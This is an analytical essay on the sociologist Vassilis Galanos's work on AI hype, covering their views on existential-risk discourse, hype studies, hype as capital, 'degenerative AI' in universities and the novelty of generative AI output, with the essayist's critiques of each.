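Galanos first gave the lecture *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk* in February 2024, to an Edinburgh course on controversies in the data society. They gave it again that year in Birmingham and Copenhagen. It covers the same subject as their paper on prestigious commentators, but by then some of the field's leading researchers were warning of existential risk too.

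The lecture uses the social construction of technology, an approach that starts from the idea that different groups interpret the same technology differently, and that their disagreement ends when one interpretation prevails. This can happen because someone solves the original problem or because people redefine it. Galanos applies this approach to both "AI" and "existential risk" in *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*. The groups range from "singularitarians", who expect machines to surpass humanity, to "job-displacementarians", who worry about work.

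Galanos also divides AI specialists into two camps. Researchers in symbolic AI, who write explicit rules for reasoning, remembered earlier losses of funding and often criticised talk of existential risk. They dismissed neural networks as advanced statistics. Neural network researchers, or connectionists, avoided calling their work "AI" until their methods succeeded, partly because they feared raising unrealistic expectations.

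Galanos had objected that Hawking and Musk knew little or nothing about programming AI. That objection does not apply to Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies most current AI. In May 2023 Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. If specialists' knowledge entitles them to a larger part in policy, as Galanos had argued, their warnings deserve a hearing too.

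Galanos proposes that Hinton helped bring about a paradigm shift in which neural networks became synonymous with AI, by embracing the name "AI" again and becoming a prominent commentator on existential risk. Understood this way, neural networks played a crucial part in shaping the European Union's AI Act, which regulates systems according to the risks they pose.

It is plausible that Hinton's reputation gave the warnings weight, and that the publicity further encouraged people to equate AI with neural networks. His part in the legislation is harder to establish. The European Commission proposed the Act, with its levels of risk, in April 2021, two years before Hinton's best-known warnings, so they could have affected the later negotiations over general-purpose models but not the original design. The division into two camps also leaves out an important disagreement with Yann LeCun, who shared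 the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for work on neural networks but has rejected the fear of extinction.

None of this answers the objection, because how a warning spread and whose position it strengthened don't determine whether it is true. The same analysis would apply to the symbolic researchers, who had reason to resent a rival's success when they called neural networks mere statistics.

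Galanos could make a better reply by drawing on the studies of expertise they already use. Knowing how to build a neural network does not make someone an authority on how governments, companies and armies will use it, and a forecast of extinction depends on both kinds of knowledge. This argument would limit Hinton's authority without dismissing it, though it would also weaken the case for relying on specialists in policymaking. Hinton's knowledge is relevant to the technical question of whether developers can keep control of systems more capable than themselves, and a sociological account of his influence is no substitute for examining his reasons on that question.

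## The Stirling lectureship and hype studies, 2024–2026

Galanos moved to the University of Stirling's business school between February and October 2024. They were a "prospective" lecturer at Stirling in an Edinburgh biography from that February. The organisers of a lecture Galanos gave at the University of Copenhagen on 10 October listed them under Stirling.

Galanos describes digital work as the meeting point of labour and new technologies, above all AI and other networked or automated workplace tools. They study how forecasts and claims to expertise change the way people work, why trade unions take an interest, and why some of the labour that keeps digital technology running is hard to see.

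Galanos gives examples of this hidden labour in *AI and The Future Of Disciplines*, the Scottish Graduate School of Social Science podcast episode about how they came to AI. Workers in Kenya moderated toxic content for ChatGPT, and underage workers at waste sites in Ghana melt old computer cables for copper without protection. Galanos thinks that changing buzzwords help to hide such work. Journalists were reporting on Facebook's moderators ten or more years ago, and there were books on the physical side of computing in the 1990s, but people writing about AI seldom cite this earlier work because it uses older words. A lecturer in digital work has good reason to study hype, because a new name can make an old labour problem look new.

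Since 2025 Galanos has coordinated two courses, The Management Challenge: An Introduction, which has more than 500 students a semester, and Business and Technology, which has more than 80 students. Galanos designed the second course and redesigned the first so that students make a documentary in groups as well as completing an individual assignment. In 2025 they also became programme director of the BA in Business Studies, at first for both single and dual honours and from 2026–27 for the dual degrees only. They also sit on Stirling's AI Advisory Board.

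Galanos has continued to study the history of AI at Edinburgh with colleagues there. In October 2024 they presented a short history of its early years, written with Chris Williams and Xiao Yang, at a workshop in Santiago de Compostela. For a project on AI's history, Galanos also interviewed Geoffrey Hinton, who took his doctorate at Edinburgh in the 1970s. In the podcast, Galanos reports that Hinton avoided the name "AI" for many years because mainstream researchers did not regard his approach as the main one. Hinton's account gives first-hand support to Galanos's earlier claim that neural network researchers avoided the name, and suggests that they did so partly because they were excluded, as well as for fear of raising expectations.

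The podcast also includes a finding from Galanos's doctoral interviews. Researchers over about 60 tended to know psychology, literature and science fiction, and treated AI as a matter of curiosity, while younger ones treated it more as a technique or a way to make money. Galanos links the difference to younger people's job insecurity. But anyone still working on AI after 60 had stayed in the field when it was unfashionable, so the older group probably contained more enthusiasts anyway.

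### From a conference panel to a working paper

Hype studies began in Amsterdam in July 2024, at a joint conference of two STS societies. Galanos and Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves, a sociologist of technology at the Open University of Catalonia, ran a double panel there called *Towards mapping and defining critical hype studies* (2024). The aim from the start was to write a paper with as many interested people as possible, according to *Multi-Author paper out* (2026), a notice from Human-IST, the institute of another co-founder, Jascha Bareis.

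Other researchers were already working on the subject. The day before, Pollock, Cheng and colleagues had held a separate panel, arguing that researchers should go beyond identifying hype as a problem and study it empirically. Robin Williams, Galanos's doctoral supervisor, was one of the convenors. Michalec (2025), in *Will the bubble burst?*, counted four panel sessions on hype at the conference and asked what anyone could usefully add after more than twenty years of the sociology of expectations. Yet Bareis told Hendrix (2026), in *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype*, that the founders had been surprised to find so little academic literature. Galanos's own thesis depends on the older work, though little of that work may have had "hype" in its title.

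The new group puts more emphasis on power. Belsunces told Hendrix that people differ greatly in their access to platforms and in how much others believe them when they talk about the future. The group calls those who start hype or profit from it "hypers", a category that includes executives, politicians, journalists and research centres. The category is wider than Galanos's "expanding experts", since a hyper may know the technology well or may claim no expertise at all.

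In June 2025, *Critical Hype Studies* (Galanos and Belsunces, 2025) invited papers for a follow-up panel at the STS Italia conference, including studies of abandoned hypes and of technologies that had progressed gradually without hype. Such cases are useful because a researcher who studies only famous hypes cannot tell what the hype contributed. One speaker, Oksana Dorofeeva, had interviewed 43 people who train machine learning models in universities and companies. They did not necessarily object to hype, but some distanced themselves from people who "overhype" AI. Her sample includes industry professionals, who were largely missing from Galanos's doctoral interviews.

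By then eight researchers were running the group, and a grant from the European STS association helped them organise its first conference, "(Don't) believe the hype", at the Open University of Catalonia in Barcelona on 10–12 September 2025. Human-IST's *First Hype Studies Conference* (2025) reports more than 400 registered participants, 80 presentations in 20 panels, 15 workshops, eight artworks and five short films. Galanos co-organised the event and also worked as a DJ. People could take part online, so the number registered is a better guide to interest than to attendance.

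The paper planned in Amsterdam, which has 21 authors and runs to 57 pages, came out in February 2026. In *Towards Mapping and Defining Critical Hype Studies*, Galanos, Belsunces Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) describe hype as a "structuring condition" closely tied to funding, legitimacy and power, and reject the idea that it is merely exaggeration or distortion. They argue that hype mobilises people and money, excludes others, and is performative, in that it helps to bring about what it describes. They also argue that it affects which futures seem possible and worth funding, often at the expense of alternatives. A small example is the psychologist in Galanos's thesis whose robot proposal could not pass an internal competition without speech recognition.

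Galanos and colleagues propose a field open to many disciplines, with methods ranging from ethnography to computation and art. They also want researchers to examine their own part in hype, involve the public and teach "hype literacy". They list a "hype paradox" among the difficulties. Bareis described what is probably the same problem to Hendrix, saying that critics of a sensational claim also give it more attention, leaving less for older and duller problems. The paradox also applies to the group, which is promoting a new field under a fashionable word, and one member, Michalec, joked about becoming a "hype (wo)man".

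The definition explains why correcting false claims is not enough to end hype. But if hype is a condition of innovation in general, it is hard to say when it is absent, and finding it in a particular case explains little. Michalec's narrower definition includes exaggerated claims, collective frenzy and strong emotion. A researcher could use it to identify technologies without hype, which the comparisons proposed in June 2025 require.

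In September 2026, Galanos, Pollock and colleagues held a roundtable in Kraków, *Hype Studies, meet STS; STS, meet Hype Studies*, on the still open question of what the study of hype achieves beyond earlier approaches to the future.

### Hype as capital

In *Eleven Theses on Technological Hype as Capital*, an essay published in the magazine *Interregnum* in July, Galanos (2025) argues that hype has an economic role. The title echoes Karl Marx's eleven "Theses on Feuerbach". Galanos observes that much of the market for innovation depends on speculation, because investors are paying for products and profits that do not exist yet. If people believe a claim, it can attract money before there is anything to sell, so hype works as a kind of currency. Galanos goes further and theorises hype as a form of capital.

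In the video interview that October, Galanos explained what sort of currency they meant by comparing gold with credit. People have usually thought of gold as valuable in itself, while credit depends on confidence that someone will pay later. Galanos calls hype informal credit, backed by expectations and signals. Hype can also be self-fulfilling, as in van Lente's cycle of promises and requirements.

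To be capital in Marx's sense, and not only a means of payment, hype has to grow through use, and it plausibly does. A company that raises money on a bold promise can hire well-known researchers, whose arrival supports a bolder promise and a larger investment. The idea also helps explain why hype persists even when insiders doubt it, since a company that stops making promises may lose investors to one that continues.

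The panel that Galanos and Belsunces organised in June 2025 provided some evidence for this. Michelle Venetucci of Yale University, who did ethnographic research in Silicon Valley between 2022 and 2024, found that the founders of two very young companies, in cryptocurrency and AI, often changed their claims as they looked for a strategy that suited investors. But when a third company raised a later round of funding, the investors based their decision on a chart of its revenue. Promises seem to work as credit mainly before a company has sales to inspect.

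The comparison between hype and credit also has a weakness. A lender knows who owes the money and when it is due, and can usually act on a default, but with hype it is often unclear who has lent what to whom. An employee whose job was reorganised around a product may lose a good deal if it fails, even without ever having believed in it, while a reader who believed a newspaper story about the product loses nothing. A theory of hype as credit needs an account of who bears these losses.

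### "Degenerative AI" and the university

In the podcast, Galanos doubts that AI will replace humanity. They say that people are too domineering to let a superior consciousness take over, and that there will never be enough electricity for sufficiently powerful AI. The first reason is weak, because people may want to stay in control and still be unable to. The second would need an estimate of how much electricity such a system would use. Galanos is more worried about smaller harms, including AI's effect on the intensity of work.

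Galanos argues that companies selling AI tools promise shorter working hours, but managers decide the hours. Someone paid for 40 hours a week still works 40 hours, and can now produce papers, peer reviews, thesis chapters and reports in a single day, which Galanos says leads to exhaustion.

Nearly all the products in that list are academic, and Galanos has given a series of talks on "degenerative AI" and universities. In 2025 they gave versions subtitled "from the matrix of metrics to Marx" at Anglia Ruskin University, Stirling and King's College London. Their keynote to Greek academic librarians that October, *Παραμορφωτική Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη και Τριτοβάθμια Εκπαίδευση και Έρευνα*, described AI with an adjective that literally means "distorting".

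The phrase combines a criticism of AI use with a criticism of managing universities by numbers. If a university judges staff by countable output, a tool that makes text easy to produce lets everyone write more, and managers can then expect more. The number of papers and reviews may rise without any more thought going into them. The reference to Marx fits because he argued in *Capital* that factory owners used machinery to make work more intense. In a talk to doctoral researchers at Stirling in March 2026, Galanos asked what a dissertation is for, which is worth asking if software can write a passable one.

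This mechanism is plausible, but records of workload and output from before and after ChatGPT would be needed to show how far it operates. Academics also control more of their own time than most employees, and some may keep the hours they save. Universities were counting publications long before generative AI, so only the additional harm comes from AI. If Galanos is right, however, the remedy lies largely with employers, who could change targets and workloads without banning the software. That makes it a matter for trade unions too. In 2026 Galanos wrote the afterword to a European Trade Union Institute book on governing AI in higher education.

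### Two talks and a book

On 16 September 2026 Galanos gave a talk at the University of Oslo titled "Hype = Exponential Expectations x Expanding Expertise". The formula combines the two branches of STS on which their work depends. Multiplying the two factors implies that there should be no hype if either is zero, although neither has a unit and the formula can't be used for actual calculation. A wild forecast from an unknown person would therefore produce no hype, and neither would a cautious forecast from a celebrity.

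Two of Galanos's own cases do not fit the formula. The story of the "sacked" supermarket robot spread from Scotland to a pan-African news channel without a prestigious commentator to promote it. Hinton's warnings were very influential, but he was speaking about a technology he had helped to create, so his expertise had not expanded very far. The formula works best for the statements by Hawking and Musk from which Galanos derived the idea of expanding expertise.

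A week later, on 23 September, Galanos gave a keynote called "AI: To Participate or to Abolish?" at a conference on human-computer interaction design in London. Galanos had given a talk with almost the same title at London's May Day Rooms the previous November. That talk, *Artificial Intelligence* (Galanos, 2025), contrasts two positions among critics of technology companies. Supporters of participation think people can reshape a technology if enough of them are included in decisions about it. Abolitionists think capitalism is part of how AI systems work, so the only honest response is to refuse and dismantle them. Galanos argues that participatory methods began as tools of collective resistance, but that powerful organisations have often taken them over.

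That is a fair warning to anyone who runs a consultation, including Galanos, who had used workshops in Granton to involve local organisations in planning. It does not show that participation must fail, and the two positions are less opposed than the title suggests. In December 2024 Galanos participated in deciding what to abolish, by contributing to a European AI Office consultation on which AI practices the AI Act prohibits. In the podcast they take a similar middle position, hoping that people will resist AI "with a cause" and without becoming neo-Luddites.

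Galanos has also written a book, *Internet, AI and Society: A Guide for the Perplexed*, with James K. Stewart, who had organised the Edinburgh seminar series Controversies in the Data Society, where Galanos spoke in 2019. An undated Tech Policy Press contributor page, *Vassilis Galanos*, lists the book as forthcoming from Wiley Blackwell. It was apparently still unpublished in late September 2026, when Galanos last updated their CV.

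### Is generative AI's output new?

In the podcast, apparently recorded in 2025, Galanos describes generative AI as a combination of AI's two main traditions, symbolic AI and neural networks. A user's prompt supplies instructions, which the system applies to "a vast database" and a model. Galanos puts "new" in quotation marks when describing the output, because it consists of "statistical rearrangements of existing things". Galanos calls its novelty debatable and the output "rather past oriented".

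The description is imprecise, because a language model normally computes each answer from an enormous set of numbers adjusted during training, rather than looking it up in a store of texts. Still, one can test the claim by asking whether such a system has produced something nobody knew before.

The mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras (2026) reported in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* that Anthropic had posted a five-page paper in December 2026, signed by its model Claude, that settled the invariant subspace problem. A Hilbert space extends ordinary geometry, in this case to infinitely many dimensions, and a bounded linear operator is a well-behaved rule for moving its points. The problem was whether every such operator has an invariant subspace, which is a smaller region, containing more than a single point, whose points all stay inside it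 when the operator moves them. Claude constructed an operator without one, proving that the answer is no. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and computer proof checkers accepted a formal version.

Mathematicians had been trying to answer this question for decades, so the model cannot have copied the answer from its training data. It may well have adapted known methods, since Per Enflo and Charles Read had built counterexamples in other kinds of space in the 1970s and 1980s. But human mathematicians also combine existing methods. If "rearrangement" includes a proof of this kind, the word no longer distinguishes the model's work from theirs. If it means that the output contains nothing new, the claim is false. "Rearrangement" may still be a reasonable description of much everyday use, such as asking a chatbot for a summary.

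Galanos's own ideas also count against the claim. In the podcast they describe the "AI effect", a folk theory that people stop calling something AI once it works. Dismissing a new proof as mere rearrangement would move the standard in a similar way. Galanos also identifies a new problem with generative AI in medicine. Earlier systems made errors too, but a language model's explanation of a prediction that is 95 per cent certain can be so persuasive that the doctor forgets the other 5 per cent.

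Galanos's account of what hype does mostly holds without the claim about novelty. It describes how forecasts attract money, change policy and give some people authority, which true forecasts can do as easily as false ones. A spectacular proof may even strengthen the account, if investors treat success in mathematics as a sign of success in medicine or office work, where answers are much harder to check.

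Judgements in hype studies about particular promises are more open to challenge. Belsunces told Hendrix that AI cannot deliver the promised profit. This is a forecast about costs and revenue, which a theory of hype cannot establish. "Responsible hype", which Galanos and Belsunces want to explore, has the same problem, because nobody can promote a technology responsibly without a good idea of what it can do. And if hype is a form of credit, deciding when to extend it requires an estimate of whether the technology can deliver. To make that estimate, Galanos would need the kind of up-to-date technical knowledge that they once found missing from AI policy.
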